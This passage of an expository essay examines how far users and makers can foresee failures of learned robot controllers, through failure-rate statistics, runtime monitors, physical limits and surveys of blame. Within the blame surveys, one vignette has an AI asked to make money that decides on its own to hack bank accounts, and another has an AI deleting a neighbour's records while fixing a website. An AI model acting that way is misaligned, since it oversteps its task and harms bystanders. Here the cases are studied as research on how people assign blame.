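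Some controllers still have more trouble with a change of task than with a change of scenery. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose reasoning model by trial and error in simulation. The model writes out its reasoning before it chooses each new position for the gripper. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded in 57.4% of runs, compared with 0.75% for π0.5 in earlier tests that Tang and colleagues cite. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, π0.5 did better, with over 90% against the reasoning model's 74.4%. Someone who used the ordinary score to forecast performance on new tasks would be wrong by 17 points about the reasoning model and by about 90 points about π0.5, so the reasoning model is easier to forecast on new tasks even though it fails more often on ordinary ones.

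Failure rates also depend on the model's settings. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 49.3% of the ordinary tasks at medium reasoning effort and 80.6% at maximum effort. A manual that gives a failure rate has to include the setting the testers used.

### What harmless runs can prove

Suppose that a maker runs a robot 300 times and nobody comes to harm. If each run carries the same chance of harm $p$, independently of the others, the chance of 300 harmless runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The value of $p$ that makes this chance 5% is the 95% upper limit on the harm rate:

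$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A robot that did harm in more than 1% of runs would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. But a robot that did harm in 0.5% of runs would have had a 22% chance of passing, so the test can't rule that rate out.

After $n$ harmless runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on a robot's rate of harm is roughly $3/n$. To show that a robot does harm less than once in 10,000 runs, a maker needs about 30,000 harmless runs. At five minutes each, these would take one robot three and a half months of continuous running, or 20 robots about five days. If one run does harm, the maker needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. A family that gives five instructions a day would take more than 16 years to reach 30,000 runs. A maker can pool records from many homes, as companies with driverless fleets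 do with records from many cars.

Published tests on real robots are far smaller. Tang and colleagues ran their trained model 30 times on a real two-armed robot, and it succeeded 18 times (60%). If the trials were independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 77%. The untrained model failed all 30 trials, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out that researchers typically compare controllers on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell them apart with confidence. Like Figure's tests, most of these published tests count unfinished tasks instead of injuries or damage.

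The upper limit applies only to conditions that the testers sampled. Let $q$ be the share of runs that take place under changed conditions. The harm rate in a home is then

$$p_{\text{home}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{tested}} + q\,p_{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose the robot never does harm under the tested conditions. The family has moved the charging station, however, so one run in ten starts from a pose nobody tested, and a fifth of those runs do harm. The harm rate in this home is then 2%, twice the limit that the 300 runs seemed to establish. Another 30,000 runs from the old pose would give no information about $p_{\text{changed}}$.

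A maker can reduce the problem by testing in a random sample of customers' homes, though the limit then applies only to the average home. Software updates cause the same problem, because harmless runs with the old network don't guarantee that the new one will be harmless.

### Generating the test runs

Because 30,000 real runs are expensive, researchers are trying to replace them with generated videos. A world model is a network that takes an image of a scene and a sequence of robot movements and generates a video of what would happen. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, trained one on about 45,000 recordings of robot arms and 83,000 of human hands. Recordings of robots mostly show successes, so world models tend to generate successes even when the movements are wrong. To counter this, the researchers altered recorded movements, for example by opening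 the gripper too early. They then rewarded the network for videos that followed the altered movements and obeyed physics, so that a released cup fell instead of hanging in the air.

The world model was tested on six controllers that other researchers had run on real robots in a project called RoboArena. Each controller had completed the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 runs. For each run, the world model received the first camera image and the controller's movements and generated a video of the rest. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The six predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and were off by 2.41 percentage points on average. The predicted ranking was also correct, except that it tied two controllers whose real totals differed by one success.

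This is a very good result for failure rates, though six averages is a small sample. It doesn't show that the method can forecast a single run. If the judge mistook ten failures for successes and ten successes for failures, the predicted failure rate for that controller would be exactly right, even though 20 of the 90 verdicts were wrong. Tu and colleagues give examples of wrong verdicts, but no overall accuracy for single runs.

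The world model also receives the controller's movements, which an operator doesn't have before the run, and forecasts only their outcome. A father about to send his robot for the soup wants to know which movements it will make. The recorded movements may also contain traces of how the run went, such as a second reach after a failed grasp.

Tu and colleagues tried something closer to a forecast. At each decision in a simulated task, π0.5 proposed four chunks of movement, the world model generated a short video of each, and another AI model picked the most promising. The success rate rose only from 27.8% to 30.0%.

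The judge that decides whether a robot succeeded in a test can also make errors. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 AI models whether the robot had succeeded. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures it recognises, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg sits firmly in its hole, none exceeded 60%. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by just over two points.

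Navasardyan and colleagues did not test GPT-5, but they included videos from RoboArena, on which no model exceeded 73%. It may seem odd that a judge of this quality could produce a correlation of 0.983. Suppose that a judge recognises 85% of successes and 61% of failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 73%. For a controller with a true success rate $s$, it would report

$$0.85\,s + 0.39\,(1-s) = 0.39 + 0.46\,s$$

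A true success rate of 30% becomes a measured rate of 53%, and a true rate of 60% becomes 67%. The measured rates rise in a straight line with the true ones, so the correlation is perfect even though the measured rates are much too high. The average error of 2.41 points is therefore stronger evidence for Tu and colleagues' method than the correlation. Either GPT-5 judged these videos better than the other models judged theirs, or the failures it counted as successes happened to balance the successes it counted as failures. If the mistakes balanced by chance, the method may do worse on other tasks, and a bias towards "success" would make robots look safer than they are.

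### Alarms that read only movements

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes what a robot can do in a demonstration from how reliably it works in everyday use, and proposes improving reliability with mechanisms placed around the controller. One such mechanism is a runtime monitor like SAFE, which bases its alarm on the network's activations. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor could rely on the robot's movements alone.

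The ActProbe monitor relies on the way controllers plan in overlapping chunks. π0, for instance, replans halfway through a chunk, so it plans the same half second twice. A large difference between the two plans means the controller is planning inconsistently, and ActProbe measures this as the average squared difference between them. It also measures the size of the commanded movements, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A network of about 24,000 parameters computes a failure score from these two measurements, along with the elapsed time and the instruction.

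The designers then have to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. ActProbe and SAFE both use conformal prediction, a method that sets the threshold with a statistical guarantee:

1. The designers run the robot until they have $n$ successful runs that the monitor was not trained on.
2. They note the highest failure score in each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. They choose the share $\alpha$ of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm.
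4. They set the threshold at the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and a tolerance of 15%, the threshold is the 85th-lowest score. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, and it sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top 15. To hold false alarms to 1%, the designers need at least 99 successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose threshold changes during a run.

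The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it and miss every failure. The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, as SAFE's extra false alarms showed. Navasardyan and colleagues note that monitors based on activations lose accuracy when researchers add clutter, change the lighting or reword the instruction.

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with several other monitors on the first quarter of each simulated run, when there is still time to intervene. They used the same measure as the SAFE tests, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. On familiar tasks, ActProbe averaged 77.3% and the best version of SAFE 76.2%. On new tasks, ActProbe averaged 73.8% and SAFE 64.8%. Huang and colleagues think that activations mix information about the scene and the robot's behaviour, and that a small monitor therefore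 learns what its training tasks look like. They did not test Park and colleagues' monitor, which reads activations as SAFE does and beat SAFE in Park and colleagues' own tests, so better ways of reading a network may match ActProbe.

On a real humanoid, ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 runs and SAFE in 5. A coin flip would have been right in about 12. The test was hard because Huang and colleagues had trained ActProbe only in simulation and on a different robot, but it was also the test most like using a robot in a new home.

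Monitoring a robot's movements also misses some failures. A controller that repeats a memorised path to the wrong place may move smoothly and never revise its plan, so its movements look like those of a success. Agia therefore combines a check on the consistency of the movements with an AI model that judges from the camera images whether the task is progressing.

### Limits on force, speed and reach

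Ordinary software between the network and the motors can enforce physical limits without having to detect that anything is wrong. It can cap the arm's speed, refuse any target outside a fixed box and stop the arm when a sensor measures too much force. Engineers can inspect this software as fully as they can inspect the PD controllers at the joints.

Speed matters especially because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed:

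$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

An arm and load with a moving mass of 5 kg have 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second and about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that work beside people in factories, lists limits on the force and pressure each part of the body may receive. The limits are based on adults' pain thresholds, so a maker cannot simply apply them to a toddler.

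With such limits, an operator can forecast that on tonight's run the gripper will stay inside its box and move no faster than 25 centimetres per second, unless the limiter or its sensors fail. This falls short of the forecast that Matthias demands, but for many injuries, knowing what the robot will not do is more useful. In Porter's care-home example, a cap on force could have made Tom's injury milder even if nobody foresaw its cause, although a robot that lifts people out of chairs needs a fairly high cap.

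Limits on force and speed don't help when the harm depends on what an object is. Throwing away a passport takes no more force than throwing away a napkin, and soup scalds a child even if the robot spills it slowly. An emergency stop can be dangerous if the robot is holding a hot pan over someone or has lifted a patient halfway out of a chair. Tight limits also make a robot less useful. For example, a robot confined to an area that excludes the stove, to prevent burns, can't cook.

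### Whether reliability is enough

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether people may rely on opaque systems that have passed such tests, mostly with medicine and the courts in mind. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they may, because evidence of a system's accuracy in a specified use matters more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors have relied on trials to prescribe drugs they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood.

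Scott Robbins, also a philosopher, gives more weight to a system's boundaries. He wants people to know what data a machine learned from, what inputs it takes, what outputs it can produce, what it is for and where it stops working. They can then confine it to a space where its mistakes do little harm, an approach that roboticists call envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, encloses hot jets of water that would be dangerous in an open kitchen.

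In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite side, arguing that people should use models they can read when the stakes are high. She distrusts explanations added to a black box afterwards, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees is sometimes wrong. She also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict reoffending about as well, and a defendant can check whether the court applied them to the right facts.

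Rudin's case is strongest for data such as ages and numbers of offences, where each entry means something by itself. A camera image consists of millions of numbers that mean little individually, and nobody has a readable model that folds towels from such images as well as a VLA does. For household robots, her advice therefore means using a simpler machine, or none, for dangerous jobs. A trolley that follows a line on the floor could carry the soup, and its owner could understand all of its rules.

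The perturbation tests strengthen her position in another way. Fei and colleagues discovered how much π0 depended on the camera angle because they thought to move the camera. With a readable model, they might have seen this dependence without a test, along with others that nobody has thought to test. Aspirin had a hidden limit of this kind, since doctors had been giving it to feverish children for decades when, around 1980, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. London could reply that medicine responded by collecting more evidence and restricting the drug's use without waiting for a full explanation, but children had already died by the time it did so.

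The value of a robot's reliability therefore depends on whether people know which conditions it was tested in and can stay within them. London's argument works well for a warehouse, which can keep its cameras, lights and shelves unchanged, but a family keeps moving the furniture. Robbins would answer that the maker should publish the limits and the family should respect them, and an owner who knowingly ignored them would resemble Simpson and Müller's driver with the 7-ton truck. But the driver can read the bridge's limit on a sign and knows roughly what the truck weighs. An owner who nudges the robot's camera while dusting may not notice that she has left the tested conditions, unless the maker has programmed the robot to check the camera's angle and not start if it has changed.

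## Studies of how well users foresee what a robot will do

Under the knowledge condition, blame depends on what the operator foresaw or should have foreseen, and operators rarely know what the engineers know. Researchers have tested users' foresight by showing people a robot, or information about one, and asking what it will do. People adjust their trust sensibly when told a robot's success rate, but they are poor at predicting the outcome of a single attempt. Explanations sometimes improve their predictions, but can also make them more confident without making them more accurate.

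### Judging a robot by its success rate

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, most of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each participant considered 16 tasks, mostly kitchen chores, that real robot arms had attempted in published tests of OpenVLA and two other learned controllers. They saw a picture of the robot before it started and up to four pieces of information. For putting a can of soup in the refrigerator, these were:

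- the robot's estimated success rate (4 out of 5, or 80%)
- its most likely way of failing (grasping the can and then halting)
- its success rate on a similar task, putting away a bottle of tea (1 out of 5, or 20%)
- a way it had failed at that similar task (trying to pick up the wrong object).

Every participant saw all 16 combinations of this information, from none to all four pieces, each with a different task. They rated, among other things, how comfortable they would be if the robot did the task in their home, and then watched a video of the attempt. The researchers chose at random whether the video showed a success or a failure, with the same odds as in the original tests. The robot's "estimates" were the test results for the task, so they were probably more accurate than a household robot's own estimates would be.

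Participants felt more comfortable with the robot when its stated success rate was higher. Descriptions of failures did not change their comfort, although most participants called them useful. All four kinds of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, but only the estimated success rate improved their predictions. With that estimate, they correctly predicted the robot's success or failure 61.9% of the time.

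The 61.9% is a low score. The average success rate was 66%, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right in about 66% of cases. Someone who predicted success whenever the rate was above 50%, and failure otherwise, would have been right in about 76%. But the score may understate what participants understood. The researchers asked participants whether they felt confident that the robot would succeed, rather than asking for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and any other answer, even a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. A cautious person who didn't feel confident about a 70% chance was therefore counted as predicting failure.

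When participants were most confident, the stated success rate averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that people may have been too confident, but the choice of tasks could also explain the result. Only one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%, so even if a participant gave her highest rating only to the best tasks, their average success rate would not be far above 76%.

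The record on a similar task is a clearer example of misleading information. In the final questionnaire, 84% of participants called it useful, more than for any of the other three kinds of information, yet it did not improve their predictions. Three members of the laboratory had picked the most similar task by the skills it required, but its success rate differed from that of the requested task by an average of 30 percentage points. Someone who wanted the tea put away and knew only the record for soup would have expected the robot to succeed four times in five, but it succeeded once in five. Nineteen participants said that the value of such a record depended on how similar the tasks were, but they had no way to measure this.

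The success rates were also uncertain, since each came from 5 to 12 attempts. Four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 28% to 99%. The participants saw the number of attempts, but most people would need help to work out such a range.

### What users wanted to know

Participants also said what else would help them decide. The most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same kinds of information. Others asked about the robot's strength, sensors and speed, how it handled changes in the room, and how bad a failure could be. Thirteen wanted real results for the exact task they had requested, and eight wanted to watch the robot try it repeatedly.

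Sheidlower and colleagues then set up an arm in the lobby of a university building, where it tried to put soup cans on a shelf and regularly failed. They questioned 14 people who watched it. One asked, "In the case of failure will it damage anything or anyone". Another worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. A success rate does not show what harm a failure could do. The researchers recommend that developers routinely report both common and worst-case failures.

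### Teaching people a robot's rules

Users might foresee more if they were taught how the robot makes its choices. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with 39 people and two simulated robots. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package on a 4-by-3 grid. The other had to reach a destination on a 6-by-5 grid and could sometimes pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each step.

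These robots are far simpler than a VLA. Each chooses the path with the highest total reward, and the reward for a step is a weighted sum of a few features:

$$R = w^{\top}\phi$$

$\phi$ lists what happens in the step, such as entering mud, and the weights $w$ give the reward or penalty for each feature. Participants had to work out the weights from examples. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward and a square of mud subtracts 3 more. The taxi then takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, but drives through it if the detour would take four. Someone who has seen only the short detour may wrongly conclude that the taxi always avoids mud. Narayan also replaced the mud and other features with coloured shapes, so participants could not rely on everyday knowledge.

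All participants watched the same demonstrations and then practised on new grids. The control group of 14 only predicted the robot's path. A second group of 13 also explained their predictions in writing. A third group of 12 saw an incorrect path based on a common mistake, explained what was wrong with it, gave the correct path and explained that too. Anyone who answered wrongly saw the right path. The participants took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

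Neither exercise significantly affected the number of correct paths. If the exercises had no effect, differences between the groups at least as large as those observed would occur by chance 53% of the time on the first test and 87% on the second. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention. But differences at least that large would occur by chance 59% of the time, and five of the 13 people in the second group did not return for the later test. Narayan estimates that a reliable study would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40, so the experiment does not show that the exercises are useless.

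Participants did much worse with the skateboard robot than with the taxi on the first test, because the skateboard robot's penalties and rewards were more closely balanced. They struggled even though the robot followed one fixed rule and made no random choices. A VLA has no short list of weights that anyone could teach its user. On the other hand, its user knows what soup and refrigerators are, whereas the participants did not know what the coloured shapes meant. Practice alone may not help much. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people repeatedly predicted the actions of a game-playing AI and saw an explanation after each prediction, but did not become more accurate.

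### Movements and signals that announce what comes next

Roboticists have also tried to make robots easier to predict by changing how they move. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer expects, and legible if the observer can infer the goal from the first part of the movement. Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand cup of two that are close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings out to the right first, the path is less predictable, but an observer can tell sooner which cup the robot will take.

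*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared body movements with other signals. The study's 210 participants watched short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, near pedestrians and chose what it would do next from six possible answers. Without any signal, they were right about 14% of the time, no better than random guessing. Accuracy rose to 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its arm, to 58% with lights, to 82% with speech and to 88% with written announcements such as "TURNING LEFT".

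Body movements tripled participants' accuracy but did not make them more confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence at 4.2 with the movements and 4.7 without a signal. When signals contradicted each other, for instance when the robot's body leaned left and the text indicated a right turn, participants were no less confident than with no signal.

Text and speech practically told participants what the robot would do, so those results mainly show that people understand and believe an announcement. People can rely on an announcement only if the robot then does what was announced. π0.5 generates a text description of its next subtask before it moves. This could serve as an announcement, but it would not warn the operator that the arm was about to knock over a glass on the way.

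A display of the robot's planned movement could give that warning. According to *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), an earlier user study found that people worked faster and more accurately when a headset showed them the robot's planned arm movements than when they used a flat display. But π0 plans only about one second ahead, so a headset could show the next second of movement but not how the task will end. That might be enough time to press a stop button, but it would not help someone decide whether to send the robot at all.

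### Explanations that raise confidence

Many researchers expect explanations to help users foresee what a machine will do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, using agents that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Each agent was trained to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw four kinds of explanation and had to name the agent's goal. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

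| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Average self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Image of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their predictions with it were close to chance. Across all four kinds of explanation, they were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and 38% of those answers were right. The best explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour. The eight participants in the household study asked for something similar, to watch the robot try the task. However, this study used Ms. Pac-Man rather than a household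 robot, and some participants found the instructions confusing.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar gap between users' confidence and their accuracy. In the study, 28 people predicted how a language model would answer a yes-or-no question, given its answer to a related one. When they also saw the model's explanation of that related answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers in 700. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

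Displays can also raise trust in a physical robot. Edmonds et al. (2019) showed 150 people videos of one successful and one failed attempt by a robot to open a medicine bottle. People who also saw a live display of the robot's steps and the forces on its gripper trusted its ability more than people who saw only the videos, although the robot was equally capable. A written summary afterwards did not raise trust, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*.

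Good explanations can improve foresight, though. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, studied simulated rescue robots that either cleared rubble as soon as they found it or explored every room first. They built a decision tree, a set of readable yes-or-no rules, that imitated the robot's choices, and had a language model put the relevant rules into words. Among 29 participants, these explanations multiplied the odds of correctly predicting the robot's next move by about four, enough to take someone from being right half the time to 80% of the time. A human expert's explanations helped about as much.

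When the language model received only examples of the robot's behaviour, without the rules, participants' odds of predicting correctly were about 14 times lower than with the rules. Together, the two ratios suggest that these explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanation did. Participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the better one. The method also can't yet explain a VLA, because its decision tree needs structured inputs, such as a list of explored rooms, and cannot use camera images.

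### What a user should have foreseen

A user who reads that her robot succeeds four times in five should foresee that it will sometimes fail. The household study suggests that ordinary people understand this, since participants' comfort rose and fell with the stated rate. But she can't be expected to foresee which attempt will fail. Even the best rule for predicting outcomes from the rates in that study would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

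A user can often foresee the consequences of a failure without help from the maker. The visitor who thought of the ceramic floor didn't need a manual, and a father doesn't need one to know that hot soup scalds. But a user can't work out from everyday experience that a robot may grab the wrong bottle or that it ignores the word "not", so she needs the maker to tell her.

The overconfidence in these experiments does not automatically excuse anyone. Most drivers sometimes speed, and that doesn't make speeding reasonable. But a driver can check the speedometer, and a supervising driver who has stopped watching the road can look up. Someone who reads a fluent, false explanation on her robot's screen has no comparable way to check it. If she relies on it and the robot does harm, whoever put the explanation there deserves much of the blame for her mistake.

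The maker usually decides how many trials to run, which failures to publish and which tasks to call similar. Makers could test whether their explanations help users before selling a robot, and such a test can be short and inexpensive. Towers and colleagues paid their 100 participants £5 each, and half finished within about 14 minutes. A company that skips such a test has little basis for complaining that its customers misjudged the robot.

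The maker controls less of the information as the owner gains experience. An owner who has sent the robot for soup 50 times has seen ten times as many attempts as the five that produced the 80% figure, all in her own kitchen.

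## Surveys of whom people blame when a machine departs from its instructions

Psychologists study blame by giving people a vignette, a short story about a harm, and asking how much blame each party deserves. In most of these experiments, people blame the machine as well as the humans, and they rarely completely excuse the person who gave the instruction. How much they blame that person depends on details of the story, some of them unrelated to what the person knew or controlled.

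### An innocent request with a criminal result

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested a case much like a robot departing from its instructions. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Fifty people rated Henry and the AI on scales from 0 to 100.

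Participants judged the AI more severely than Henry on every measure. On average, they scored it 78 for blame, against 45 for Henry, and 80 for causing the losses, against 42. They also thought the AI better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% the AI's autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm. They disagreed widely about how much to blame Henry, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

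The AI in this story is a program without a body, and the vignette states that it "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. Hacking hundreds of accounts also takes planning, whereas a robot may throw away a passport because somebody nudged its camera. People might therefore blame a robot for such a mistake less than they blamed this AI.

In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, and then swapped the roles of Henry and the AI. The table gives the average blame scores.

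| What happens in the story | Henry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Henry mentions that he needs money, and the AI chooses both goal and means | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and Henry chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed a human more than a machine for doing the same thing. They gave Henry, the human, 50 points of blame for asking for money without suggesting a crime, and gave the AI 26. They gave Henry 94 points for choosing to hack, and the AI 74.

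In the third story, Henry gives no instruction and only tells the AI about his political plans and his need for funds. Participants still gave him 49 points of blame, almost the same as the 50 he received when he made an innocent request for money. It is therefore hard to attribute the 50 points to the request itself. Some participants may have blamed him because he stood to gain, or may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

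The researchers then added the AI's developer, who had failed to run adequate security tests. In this new story, Henry also went grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it. Henry's blame still fell to about 36, while the AI's hardly changed. The comparison is inexact, because different people took part and the new story left out Henry's political plans. But evidence of his carelessness is unlikely to have reduced his blame, so the most likely explanation is that participants now had another human to blame.

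When Henry ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored test results showing that the AI could help attack banks, participants thought the developer was better able than Henry to foresee the harm. They still blamed Henry more, by 88 points to 78, giving more weight to his intention than to foresight.

In the last experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants' blame of Henry for the innocent request fell to 28, although he had done nothing differently. Google DeepMind's robots are similarly divided into a planning model and a VLA. If the effect carries over to robots, an operator may get less blame from people who have read a technical description of her robot than from people who have only heard that "the robot did it".

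### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

A machine can't pay damages, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the machine's share. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases with losses of $100,000:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses a recording to convince her husband that someone has kidnapped her.
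- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reveals long excerpts to strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

The case of the deleted records is the closest to a robot that carries out an errand wrongly. In each case, the company that made the AI also ran it. Before starting, the jurors learned that a party is at fault only if it acted without care, the harm would probably not have happened without the act, and reasonable observers could foresee such harm from that kind of act. The last condition concerns only kinds of harm, so a party can be at fault even if it could not predict what would happen on a particular run.

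The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the maker and the AI. About 36% of them gave the AI a share in at least one case. They did so in 37% of judgments about the deleted records but in only 10% of those about the diet. The researchers then told them that the law does not treat an AI as a person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

Three jurors had made the same division in the case of the novel: 10% to the author, 40% to the maker, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One of them then moved the AI's whole share to the maker, giving 10, 55 and 35. Another scaled everybody up in proportion. If $a$ is the AI's share and $s$ a party's original share, the new share is

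$$\frac{100\,s}{100-a}$$

which gives about 12, 47 and 41. The remaining juror chose 25, 30 and 45, so the maker's share fell even though there was more fault to distribute. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault from the damages, this juror's author would recover $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the maker had taken over the AI's share.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe the AI's share of blame ending up with the user or the victim. How common this is depends on who one thinks should take on that share. If the maker should absorb all of it, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). The user's share rose in 48 of these and the victim's in 40, with some overlap. If everyone else's share should instead rise in proportion, leakage occurred in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%), and the user received more than a proportional share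 in 16. Users often take on some of the AI's blame, though usually no more than in proportion to their original share. This resembles the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the human nearest to a failed machine.

Some American rules set a threshold of fault, and a small change that crosses it can be very expensive. Nguyen and colleagues explained one of four such rules to some of the jurors, and rules without a threshold to the rest. All the jurors then divided the fault again while a calculator showed them what each party would pay. The table gives the estimated increase in the share of judgments on the side of the threshold that favours the victim.

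| Rule | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 |
| A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | 4.7 |
| A defendant with any fault can owe all the damages due to the victim | 0.6 |
| A defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe all the damages due to the victim | 6.8 |

Each of these effects could be due to chance, but together they average 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6, so the thresholds probably have a small effect. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold after the jurors had learned about it. One juror raised the maker's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the data was safe, which the case did not mention. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. None of the jurors who crossed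 a threshold mentioned the rule in their explanations.

### A commander and a machine pilot

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a vignette based on Sparrow's example of the autonomous bomber. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI called EMEX2 for others. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

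People considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the AI less responsible than the human pilot. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and about at the middle in Japan. People held the general, who had ordered only the attack on the factory, more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average rating for the general and the pilot together, whether the pilot was human or AI, did not differ significantly between the two versions in any country.

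People therefore seem to assign as much responsibility as before but distribute it differently. They shift some of it from the pilot to the commander, but still hold the commander of the AI less responsible than the human pilot. Sparrow's gap returns in another form, because people assign part of the responsibility to EMEX2, which nobody can put on trial or punish.

Kneer and Christen take their results as support for Danaher's "retribution gap", the unmet desire to punish somebody for harm caused by a robot. However, they asked about responsibility, not punishment, and a person can hold a machine responsible without wanting it punished.

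### Why the results conflict

Other experiments have found that people blame the human more than the machine. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, told 179 Americans about a robot that attacks a man in its owner's fenced backyard. When the man was an elderly neighbour with dementia, participants blamed the owner about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale. When the man was a criminal, they praised the robot 0.7 points more than the owner. The owner had given no instruction, so the start-button view implies that he should have been less open to blame than Henry, who asked for money. Yet participants blamed the owner more than his robot, while those who judged Henry blamed him less than his machine.

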